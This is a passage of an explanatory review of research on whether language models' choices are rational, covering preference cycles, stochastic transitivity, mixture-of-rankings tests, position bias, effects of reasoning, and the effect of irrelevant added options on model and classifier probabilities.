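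In every set, the models got the chances as numbers, which is a more serious difference from the original experiment. Tversky showed people each chance as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so that they couldn't calculate a gamble's average payout. He expected some of them to ignore small differences in chance and choose the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between the first and last gambles. The models had no perceptual reason to ignore a small difference, so these gambles may be a poor test of whether a language model's choices can form a cycle.

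### Choosing the worse of two wrongs

In the later study, *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested moral judgments instead of gambles and used exact probabilities instead of samples. They asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation was a one-sentence vignette in which someone violated one of seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, physical care and emotional care. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. In another, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike.

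Seven vignettes make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used six blocks of vignettes, from the most to the least severe, and presented each block in two versions with Situations 1 and 2 swapped, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They told the model to answer only "1" or "2" and read the probability it assigned to each. One query per prompt was enough, whereas an animal researcher has to estimate such probabilities from repeated trials.

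Without sampling error, each test becomes a yes-or-no check. Weak stochastic transitivity required the majority choices to fit one ranking. A strict version required the model to follow that ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair. The mixture model test checked whether combining the 5,040 possible rankings of seven options could reproduce the 21 probabilities.

| Model | Weak, of 12 sets | Strict, of 12 sets | Mixture, of 12 sets |
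|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The weak result is better than it looks, because only 0.24% of sets would pass if a coin toss decided the majority choice in each pair. A set fails if any three of the seven vignettes form a cycle.

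The mixture result is less damning than it looks, because an exact test counts violations too small to detect in a sample. Suppose a model chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99%, and A over C 95%. It passes the strict test, but 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is 1.03, just above the mixture model's limit of 1. Something like this must have happened with Llama 4, which passed the strict test once but never passed the mixture test. Twenty choices per pair couldn't have revealed such a small excess. Differences between the tests therefore partly explain the contrast between 11 violations in 600 tests and 47 mixture failures in 60. An exact test also depends on how much rounding error it tolerates, which the paper gives as a symbol without a value.

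The detailed results contain one good candidate for a real cycle. In the second block, the same three vignettes formed a cycle for GPT-5.2 in both presentation orders:

- a staff member talks loudly and interrupts the mayor's speech
- a boy tells a woman that she looks just like her overweight bulldog
- a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product

DeepSeek's choices formed a cycle among the same three, also in both orders. A preference for the first or second position can't explain a cycle that appears in both orders. But the question had only one wording, and the paper doesn't report how far each choice was from 50%, so the cycle could result from near-ties.

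### What happens when the order is reversed

In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed a model's ranking or the triples that violated transitivity. This standard is strict, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven counts as a change. Two of the four unchanged cases are the cycles just described. Only the other two, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same complete ranking in both orders.

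Some of the changes were extreme. With the first block in its original order, Grok judged a man who keeps his wife from leaving home to be the worst of the seven cases, and a US ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans to be the least bad. With the order reversed, it judged the ambassador the worst and the husband the least bad.

The reversed set was also the only one in which Grok passed the strict test, and it passed the mixture test there too. Position bias can produce a perfect ranking. Suppose a model always chooses the situation shown first. If the pairs appear as A–B, A–C and B–C, it chooses A, A and B, which fits the ranking A, B, C with complete certainty. Reversing every pair produces the ranking C, B, A with equal certainty, while showing the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A produces a perfect cycle. Using a single presentation order can therefore make a model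 that ignores the content look either fully consistent or fully inconsistent.

### How averaging creates a ranking

Many studies of AI morality average each model's answers. When Wasson and colleagues did this over all 12 sets, the results looked more orderly. Four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, and those four all ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini's average passed the mixture test even though none of its 12 separate sets had.

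Pooling can create cycles, but it can also make opposite cycles cancel out. Suppose a model judges three situations in two sets.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% | 1.40, too high |
| Set 2 | 30% | 30% | 90% | −0.30, too low |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 65% | 0.55, fits a mixture |

In the first set, the language model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the second, it judges each pair the opposite way. Neither set fits the mixture model, which requires the sum to lie between 0 and 1. But the average of the two sets gives the ranking A, B, C, which the language model never used. The average even satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because 65% is more than 60%.

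If each set fits the mixture model, so does their average, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings. Llama 4's average fails, so at least one of its separate sets must also fail. Four averages pass, but this is little evidence that the separate sets behind them do, because averaging can hide failures.

According to the paper, the averaged rankings matched none of the separate ones, but this is true only of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it produced in both orders of the fourth block, so for this model the average isn't purely an artefact.

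The 12 sets also differ in both block and order. Averaging the two orders of one block is a standard way to cancel position bias, because both contain the same vignettes. Averaging across blocks mixes up different options, since each block has different vignettes and a model can rank them differently without contradicting itself. A useful further test would be to average only the two orders and analyse each block separately. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities needed to do this.

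### One ranking, several or none

Wasson and colleagues conclude that when a model's choices are transitive, a single ranking usually describes them better than a mixture of rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, come closer to the opposite view. They had seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, compare 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit.

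In nearly every case, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than the independent-noise model could explain. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and presentation order fixed. They then fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of several noisy rankings, and it often predicted new choices better than a single noisy ranking did.

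The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A noisy ranking of this kind is equivalent to a mixture of exact rankings, so choices that fitted the model of Chawla and colleagues perfectly would also pass the mixture test of Wasson and colleagues. But Chawla and colleagues tested which of two models predicts better, and the better model can still be wrong in detail. Both groups found that one set of values plus independent noise describes the choices poorly.

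Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the many authors and value systems behind a model's training data, but their factual tasks give some reason to doubt this. When OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of cities, the best-fitting mixture was spread over the equivalent of nearly five rankings. Only one ranking of cities by population is correct, so the extra rankings are more likely to capture patterns of error than different values. The same could be true of some of the rankings in the moral task.

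### Answers before and after reasoning

Both studies from Davis-Stober's group took the model's choice from a single token. Song and colleagues began each answer with "I choose Gamble" and let the model add one token, because some base models otherwise rambled (one chose Gamble 1, then Gamble 2, then neither). Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" before the model had written anything. Together, the two labels had at least 98% of the probability on average, so other answers hardly affected the result. But this method requires access to the token probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers also had to switch off reasoning, the text that many newer models write before they answer.

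Letting a model reason before it answers can change its answer a great deal. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested how models interpret words such as "some", which can mean "some but not all" or "some and possibly all". Letting Qwen3-8B reason first changed how often it chose one of these readings by about 40 percentage points. In Phi-4-reasoning, brief reasoning changed the model's answers on one task but hardly affected the odds read from the answer token. The two measures can therefore give different results, although this task tested the meaning of words rather than preferences.

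There is some evidence that reasoning makes choices more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on transitivity and three other axioms of rational choice. In the transitivity test, a model compared three options two at a time and could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". One trio was telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent when that leads to a death. The score was the share of trios without a violation. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't.

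The improvement may come from arithmetic, since the reasoning models tended to choose the gamble with the higher average payout without being told to. Choices made by comparing such numbers are always transitive. In the tests of the other axioms, some prompts included an instruction to maximise money. Moral dilemmas usually have no such number to compare, so a gain on gambles needn't carry over to the choices that Wasson and colleagues studied.

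The test was also less demanding than those used on animals. A model that answered at random and never said "Indifferent" would pass on 75% of trios, as would a cichlid choosing at random. Tak and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so each prompt produced one fixed answer. For a model that answers immediately, this is the answer it would give most often if sampled repeatedly. A reasoning model writes hundreds of tokens first, and taking the most probable token at each step produces only one of many possible lines of reasoning, which may not lead to the model's most frequent answer.

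One of their examples shows that a model's answer doesn't always follow from its reasoning. When Qwen3-8B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, it wrote that an AI can't receive money and has no personal preferences, raised the question of what the user expected, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then answered "B", the $30.

Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make their models' moral choices more transitive. Testing this would mean going back to sampling, because a model's choice would depend on the reasoning it happens to write first. Measuring each choice rate to within two or three percentage points takes about 400 answers per prompt, so the study's 252 prompts would require about 100,000 reasoned answers per model.

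## Thousands of paired choices: do cycles vanish in more capable models?

Researchers can check a model's choices against every possible ranking of seven vignettes, but not of hundreds of options. For larger sets, they usually fit one utility scale to the choices and check how well it predicts them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. It tested 23 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and many open-weight models.

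In each prompt, the team described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they presented each pair ten times in each order, for a total of 20 answers. The answers had no consequences, so these are stated preferences.

### Turning choices into a scale

The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would have been expensive. The team started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a first version of the scale. They then kept adding pairs whose two outcomes were close together on the scale and had appeared in few comparisons, since they could learn the most about the order from those choices.

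The scale follows a model of choice named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and its own amount of noise, measured by a variance, σ². At every choice, the utility of each outcome varies around its average in a bell curve, and the higher one wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(xy) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If x leads by one standard deviation of the difference, it is 84%.

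A computer can fit averages and variances to any set of choices, even random ones, so a fitted scale does not by itself show that a model has consistent preferences. The better test is how often the scale predicts the option that the model prefers, and this accuracy rose steadily with model size. The scale also had some success outside forced choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

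### What a falling cycle rate measures

Mazeika and colleagues estimated how often preferences formed cycles by drawing triples of outcomes at random. The probability of a cycle fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

Random triples are an easy test, though. Most people could easily rank a pet parrot, a cured child and a fall in global poverty. Tversky's gambles and Waite's raisin tubes were harder because each option was slightly better than its neighbour in one respect and slightly worse in another. A low cycle rate can also leave many cycles, since 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples and 1% of those is about 207,000.

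A model's cycle rate can also fall without any change in how it ranks its options. Suppose a chooser assigns fixed, equally spaced values to A, B and C, and its choices follow the softmax formula. An experimenter records one choice for each pair.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C | Chance that the three choices form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 75% | 90% | 11% |
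| 90% | 98.8% | 2% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 0.5% |

From the second row down, the ranking is the same and only the firmness of the choices changes, yet the cycle rate falls from 22% to 0.5%. If the experimenter repeated each pair many times and took the majority choice, none of these four choosers would produce a cycle. The larger models in *Utility Engineering* chose more firmly, which may explain some of the fall in cycles. To find out how much, researchers could compare the observed cycle rate with the rate that the fitted scale predicts for choices of that firmness.

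### When the model has to start the task

*AI Revealed Preferences* looked for the same trend in choices that had consequences. Its 20 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two work tasks and started on it. The tasks came from GDPval, a set of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. To save money, the team stopped the work after 300 tokens, but the models weren't told this before choosing.

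The 200 questions came from ten categories, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. The team divided them into 20 sets, each with one question per category, and compared questions only within a set. This gave 900 pairs and 2,400 triples. The same method with 180 tasks from nine sectors of the economy gave 720 pairs and 1,680 triples.

On questions, the cycle rate fell as capability rose (r = −0.67, p < 0.01, using the logarithm of the rate). The team measured capability with an index that combines several benchmarks, and the correlation stayed between −0.64 and −0.82 when they substituted six other measures. One of the six was the model's release date (r = −0.69), so the trend may reflect anything that changed as models became newer.

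Reasoning is one possible explanation. Nine of the 12 most capable models could reason before choosing, compared with two of the eight least capable. The models that could reason also had much weaker position biases, which could have affected the cycle counts because the team counted cycles in the raw choices.

### Should position bias count?

The team measured position bias in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. A model with a bias of 200 points picks the option in its favoured position 76% of the time when the two options are equally attractive. On work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points towards the first option, which gives that option odds of 257 to 1 against an equally attractive one.

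Such a bias creates cycles here because the team randomised which task came first. A model that always takes the first task is in effect choosing between the tasks at random, so about a quarter of its triples will be cycles. When the team excluded models with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation on questions weakened to −0.60 (p = 0.02, 14 models). On work tasks it was −0.25 and not significant (p = 0.42, 13 models). Five of the seven models excluded for work tasks were among the eight least capable, so their biases could have produced much of the original trend.

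The team still considers the unfiltered results more representative, because a model that makes cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable if we care about how a model behaves in use, since a trader who controls the order of the offers could exploit a position bias as easily as a cyclic preference.

It's a poor reason if the question is whether the model ranks the tasks consistently. A model that always takes the first option can produce a perfect ranking or many cycles, depending on how the experimenter orders each pair, so its cycle rate doesn't measure its preferences among the tasks. The team also removed position bias when measuring how strong preferences were, but not when counting cycles.

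The filtered correlation is better evidence about rankings, but 13 models are too few for it to be conclusive. A 95% confidence interval around −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, which includes a trend as strong as the trend on questions. Leaving out the biased models also discards evidence of any preferences they have. Showing every pair several times in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would keep those models in the analysis.

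### Few cycles, but the wrong proportions

A model with no cycles may still not fit a single preference scale with noise. Suppose it chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 85%. Its majority choices contain no cycle, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires it to choose A over C at least 95% of the time, the higher of the other two rates.

Chawla and colleagues tested for such shortfalls in their seven models, the largest of which was Qwen 3.6 35B. They scored each of the 50 items in a task by its average win rate against the other 49. If one set of values plus noise explains the choices, a larger gap in value should never make a choice less lopsided, so they fitted a curve in which the win rate never falls as the gap between two scores widens. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and checked whether the real choices fell further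 short of strong stochastic transitivity than the simulated ones.

The test detected departures beyond chance in nearly all 28 combinations of model and task when the team pooled the prompts, and in all 28 when it analysed each wording and order separately. In the separate analyses, the average shortfall beyond chance was 0.02 percentage points when Qwen 3.6 35B compared city populations, but 9.2 points when OLMo 3 7B chose whom a runaway car should hit. With so many choices, the test can detect departures too small to matter.

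The separate analyses also rule out position bias less well than they seem to. Suppose that, without position bias, a model's log-odds are 1 for choosing A over B and 1 for choosing B over C. Position bias then adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing whichever item comes first. The prompts show B before A, B before C, and C before A.

| Choice | One fixed order | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
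| A over B | 50% | 69% |
| B over C | 88% | 69% |
| A over C | 73% | 84% |

In the fixed order, A beats C less often than B beats C, which violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the model has only one set of values. Averaging the two orders removes the violation. The pooled analysis balanced the orders but combined four wordings, and a model's values might differ between wordings. Averaging the orders within each wording would solve both problems.

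Chawla and colleagues say that every model of this type, including Thurstone's, implies strong stochastic transitivity. That holds only if all the options are equally noisy, and *Utility Engineering* let the noise differ. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The formula gives A over B 84% of the time, B over C 63%, and A over C 75%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%, so these choices violate it even though they come from one scale with independent noise. The rejection therefore applies to scales with equal noise, and scales with unequal noise would need a separate test.

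### How much do several rankings explain?

Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings would predict the choices better than one. They set aside a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the rankings to the rest, and predicted the missing choices. The fit could use up to five rankings, each with some chance of choosing at random between the two options instead of following the ranking. Allowing several rankings reduced the prediction error most on moral choices and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

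Several rankings can't explain every case. In eight of the 28 combinations, including Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, the fit put nearly all its weight on one ranking, even though the test had rejected a single ranking with equal noise there too. Unequal noise might explain these cases, and so might noise that affects several items together. The researchers say they can't distinguish this second kind of noise from multiple rankings. Four other combinations needed the equivalent of more than four rankings, but the method became less reliable with five when the team tried it on artificial data with known answers.

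These gains are compatible with the poor results for mixtures that Wasson and colleagues found on moral vignettes. If extra rankings cut a typical error from ten percentage points to three, predictions improve, but an exact test still rejects the mixture.

### When neither option is preferred

A forced choice produces an answer even if the model has no preference, and those answers can create cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" even after the two options were swapped, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000.

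They conclude that the model has learned to express indifference by always answering "A". Their evidence is that the utility scale predicts choices better when they average the two orders, which turns "always A" into 50:50. But averaging would improve the fit just as well if the model had a slight preference and a position bias strong enough to override it. A smaller change in the money would help distinguish these explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, $3,100 should be enough to tip its choice. If it still answered "A" in both orders, the bias would be overriding a preference for the larger sum.

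A more direct approach is to let models decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Each model gave one of these two answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The researchers also gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas in which the values conflicted, and the models differed widely in their responses. Llama models mostly still picked a side, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models almost never did.

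Leaving out the neutral answers made the abstract rankings better predictors of forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many of the original forced answers reflected weak preferences or none. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained for a reliable ranking.

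A model that answers "depends" isn't necessarily indifferent. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the case, and a person might well refuse to answer in general. Some models may also pick a neutral answer because it is available and safe. The high rates show that forced choice conceals something, but they don't measure how often a model is indifferent between the two options.

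If smaller models are indifferent more often, forcing them to choose will produce more cycles even if their real preferences never conflict. A model that leaves most pairs undecided may produce no cycles, but it then fails completeness. A cycle rate is easier to interpret alongside the share of pairs on which the model would rather not choose.

### Decisions under uncertainty

A model with few cycles may also still trade off risks differently from one case to the next. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this with medical decisions by DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each patient, a model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, it estimated the probability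 that the patient was ill.

The researchers used the decisions and the estimates to infer how large a penalty the model assigns to each kind of error. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.6 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.8 for diagnosing it, 1.0 for ruling it out and 0.6 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 50% it should diagnose the illness, and at 5% it should rule it out.

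The best-fitting costs predicted 61% of decisions for Llama 4 Scout, 73% for DeepSeek-R1, 75% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 82% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When the researchers asked the models to state their costs, those costs predicted only 24% to 60%. The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions they were tested on. A high score can also be uninformative, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferring predicts nearly all of those decisions.

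Adding a probability to the prompt raised the scores to between 85% and 100%, even when it was the model's own earlier estimate. But the best-fitting penalties also changed, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. When the prompt included its own estimate, the choices of GPT-5 with high reasoning fit one set of penalties in every case, but a different set best explained its choices without the estimate. A model's choices can therefore be consistent within each type of prompt without reflecting values that hold across both.

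### Newer models and amounts that don't add up

A stricter test, given to more recent models, covers amounts of money as well as the order of preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open-weight models. Each model read a description of a traveller or tenant and estimated what that person would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. The test concerns a model's judgments about someone else's preferences, but the same logic applies to the model's own preferences.

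Suppose a model's answers imply that a person would prefer offer B to A until B cost $20 more, and C to B until C cost $30 more. C should then be worth $50 more than A. If the model's answer is $35 when C is compared directly with A, its answers still fit the ranking C, B, A, but no set of dollar values can reproduce all three.

Ford and colleagues made 96 comparisons of this kind for each model, with 15 answers to every question. The direct amount differed significantly from the sum of the steps in 6% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model. The two methods showed significant preferences for opposite offers in at most four of the 96. As with the choice rates that Chawla and colleagues studied, the order of preference was usually consistent even where the amounts didn't add up.

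The models were less consistent when the type of question changed. The researchers also asked for the most the person would pay for each item separately, then checked whether the difference between two prices matched the model's direct comparison of the two offers. The two methods disagreed significantly in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model, and favoured opposite offers in one to six. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals on both tests, while GPT-5.5 had none on the first and one on the second.

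The size of a model's errors is a better guide to its consistency than the number of significant disagreements, because even a small discrepancy is detectable when a model's answers vary little from run to run. After the researchers fitted the best single set of dollar values for flats, the typical remaining error was $38 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $52 for GPT-5.5, compared with $142 for the older Llama 3.3 70B. The two newer models came closer to a single scale, but the researchers could still reject it for both in all nine combinations of product and customer.

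## Adding an irrelevant option to a language model's menu

Hunger may explain why a third option changed some starlings' choices, but it can't explain a shift in a language model that carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. The third option is still part of the prompt, so it can change the scores the model gives to the labels of the first two. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the odds between those two stay the same when the third is added.

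### Portfolios with a worse third option

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, reports how seven open-weight and five proprietary models chose between investment portfolios in June 2026. Each model answered with a single label, without reasoning first. The portfolios had expected returns between 2% and 18% and standard deviations, a measure of risk, between 10% and 55%. To cancel position bias, Buchanan and Foster showed the options in different orders and averaged the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another).

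The models did well on the simpler tests. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000 in the table of results, although the text gives a minimum of 0.957, which apparently leaves out Claude 4.5 Haiku. When a model's first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, the score is the share of cases in which it also chooses A over C. Random choices would score 0.5 on average. Haiku's 0.857 means that it chose C over A in about one chain in seven, forming a cycle.

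Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. Scores for independence ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. The score for each menu is

2 / (1 + exp|D|)

where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios. The term exp|D| is simply the factor by which the odds changed. If the odds of choosing A over B move from 2:1 to 3:1, the factor is 1.5 and the score is 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. If the odds don't change, the factor is 1 and so is the score. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds, and 0.920 to a change of about 17%. These are only rough equivalents, because each model's score is an average over many menus.

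Both original portfolios beat the third, so it has no target to favour, unlike the decoys in the animal experiments. The experiment therefore tests the constant-ratio rule, not the attraction effect. A large enough shift in the odds between the original portfolios would also break regularity. If those odds move from 2:1 to 3:1 in A's favour, A's share rises above its original 67% unless the third portfolio is chosen at least 11% of the time.

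### Firm preferences and low scores

The index measures changes in the strength of a preference, so a model can keep its options in the same order and still score badly. If the odds of choosing A over B fall from 1,000:1 to 100:1, the score is 0.18, yet the model still chooses A 99% of the time. A model can also reverse its preference and score well. If the odds move from 1.1:1 in favour of A to 1.1:1 in favour of B, the score is 0.90. Buchanan and Foster say that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable and that instability shows only when two options are nearly equal. The index can't be used to confirm this because it doesn't count reversals.

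Firmness seems to account for much of the variation among the seven open-weight models. The last column shows how much a model's log-odds change for each extra point of value, which equals one percentage point of return.

| Model | Transitivity | Independence | Log-odds per point of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.48 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.25 |
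| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.04 |

Models with firmer preferences had lower independence scores, with only one pair of neighbours in the ranking out of order. The proprietary models fit this pattern less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the second-firmest preferences of all 12 models but an independence score of 0.802.

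Buchanan and Foster instead suggest that low independence scores are linked to position bias, because models that failed to treat two identical portfolios equally also tended to score low for independence. But both scores use the same formula, which gives lower scores to models with large log-odds. Gemma 2 9B is a counterexample, since it treated identical portfolios almost equally but scored only 0.327 for independence.

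A training experiment suggests that firmer preferences lower the independence score. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained to have the same, nearly neutral attitude to risk but different firmness of preference, set at 1, 2 and 4 units of log-odds per point of value. Their independence scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively. All three copies treated identical portfolios almost exactly equally, so position bias can't explain the fall.

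Suppose an extra option shrinks every log-odds gap by 10%. A chooser whose gap falls from 2 to 1.8 scores 0.90, and one whose gap falls from 8 to 7.2 scores 0.62. The second chooser scores much worse, although its probability of choosing its favourite falls only from 99.97% to 99.93%, while the first chooser's falls from 88% to 86%. Studies of how often an irrelevant option changes a decision should report changes in probability and reversals alongside this index.

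The violations persisted across three versions of the prompt, with Gemma 4 scoring between 0.12 and 0.28 and Gemma 2 between 0.31 and 0.35. Training can reduce them, at least on menus like those used in training. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to be about half as averse to risk, it scored 0.587. With extra penalties during training, including one for letting a worse third option change the odds between the other two, it scored 0.800, and its preferences were about as firm.

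### Nearly 300,000 calls to a decision model

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a much larger test on Jev, a model that customers use over the internet. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before making 299,463 calls to the model, which cost less than $7 in total.

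Most of the texts were customer requests, which Jev had to match to labels from a set of 77 or 150. The rest were news stories in four categories. For each text, the researchers paired the correct label with the wrong label that Jev had found most plausible in an earlier run. They then added a third label and measured the change in the log-odds between the first two. This analysis covered the 647 of the 2,500 texts for which Jev had originally given both labels at least 5% probability.

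Jev often gives slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice, so even a useless third label would seem to have some effect. To correct for this noise, Rajput and colleagues ran every menu twice. Suppose a third label truly shifts the log-odds by 0.3, and each measurement has a random error with standard deviation 0.1. The squared difference between the short and long menus then averages 0.11, of which 0.09 comes from the true shift and 0.01 from the error in each measurement. Two runs of the same menu differ only because of error, so their squared difference averages 0.02. Subtracting 0.02 from 0.11 leaves 0.09, and its square root is the true shift of 0.3. If one menu is noisier than the other, the researchers calculate the squared difference between runs for each menu and subtract the average of the two.

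After this correction, every kind of added label moved the log-odds on the customer requests. The typical shift ranged from 0.20 for an unrelated label to 0.52 for a paraphrase of the wrong answer, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would lower a probability of 70% to about 63% or raise it to about 76%. On the banking requests, adding a label other than the paraphrase changed Jev's top choice 5% to 6% of the time, whereas repeating the same menu changed it 1% of the time.

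Some of the added labels were news topics unrelated to the request and took at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding them still shifted the log-odds between the first two labels by 0.20 to 0.23. Since those two labels kept almost all the probability, the shift must have raised the probability of one of them, except perhaps where Jev was already almost certain. This looks like a violation of regularity, although Rajput and colleagues leave a formal test to future work.

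The direction of the shifts doesn't follow a simple rule. A label resembling the wrong answer moved the odds towards the correct one by 0.10 on average when it came last in the list. This supports the similarity hypothesis and counts against the attraction effect. But the similarity hypothesis also predicts that a label resembling the correct answer will move the odds away from that answer. Such a label had no detectable effect when it came last, and it moved the odds towards the correct answer by 0.10 when it came first.

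### Writing the wrong answer twice

The paraphrase test shows that breaking the constant-ratio rule can be sensible. Economists often illustrate the problem with a commuter who takes a car half the time and a red bus half the time. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, then under the constant-ratio rule the commuter would take each of the three a third of the time. The commuter seems more likely to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

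Rajput and colleagues did the same with labels, adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer to the menu. The first row below shows Jev's average probabilities before they added it, and the other rows show the two predictions and the result.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| Predicted by the constant-ratio rule | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Predicted if the two wordings split one share | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
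| Observed | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct answer kept nearly all its probability, as the car does in the second version of the story. Jev gave the paraphrase only about a third of the probability shared by the two wordings of the wrong answer. If a classifier obeyed the constant-ratio rule, listing the wrong answer twice would have made it much less sure of the correct one. A low score on an independence test is therefore not necessarily a fault when the added option duplicates one already on the menu.

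### Longer menus and separate scores

The distortion grew as the menu got longer. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 on a menu of four options, 0.68 on a menu of 32 and 1.02 on a menu of 255. With labels from the same subject, the shift reached 0.80 on a menu of 255. Unrelated padding also lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4% and tended to move the odds against the correct answer. Longer input alone doesn't seem to explain the distortion. When Rajput and colleagues kept the menu at two options and sent up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions in the same call, the average probability of the correct answer changed by less than 0.06 percentage points.

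They then asked a separate yes/no question about each label instead of presenting a menu. This made the scores almost perfectly independent, with shifts of no more than 0.02, because Jev answers each question independently of the other labels, so adding a label can't change the scores of those already there. This is like a bee giving each flower a fixed value instead of comparing two flowers directly.

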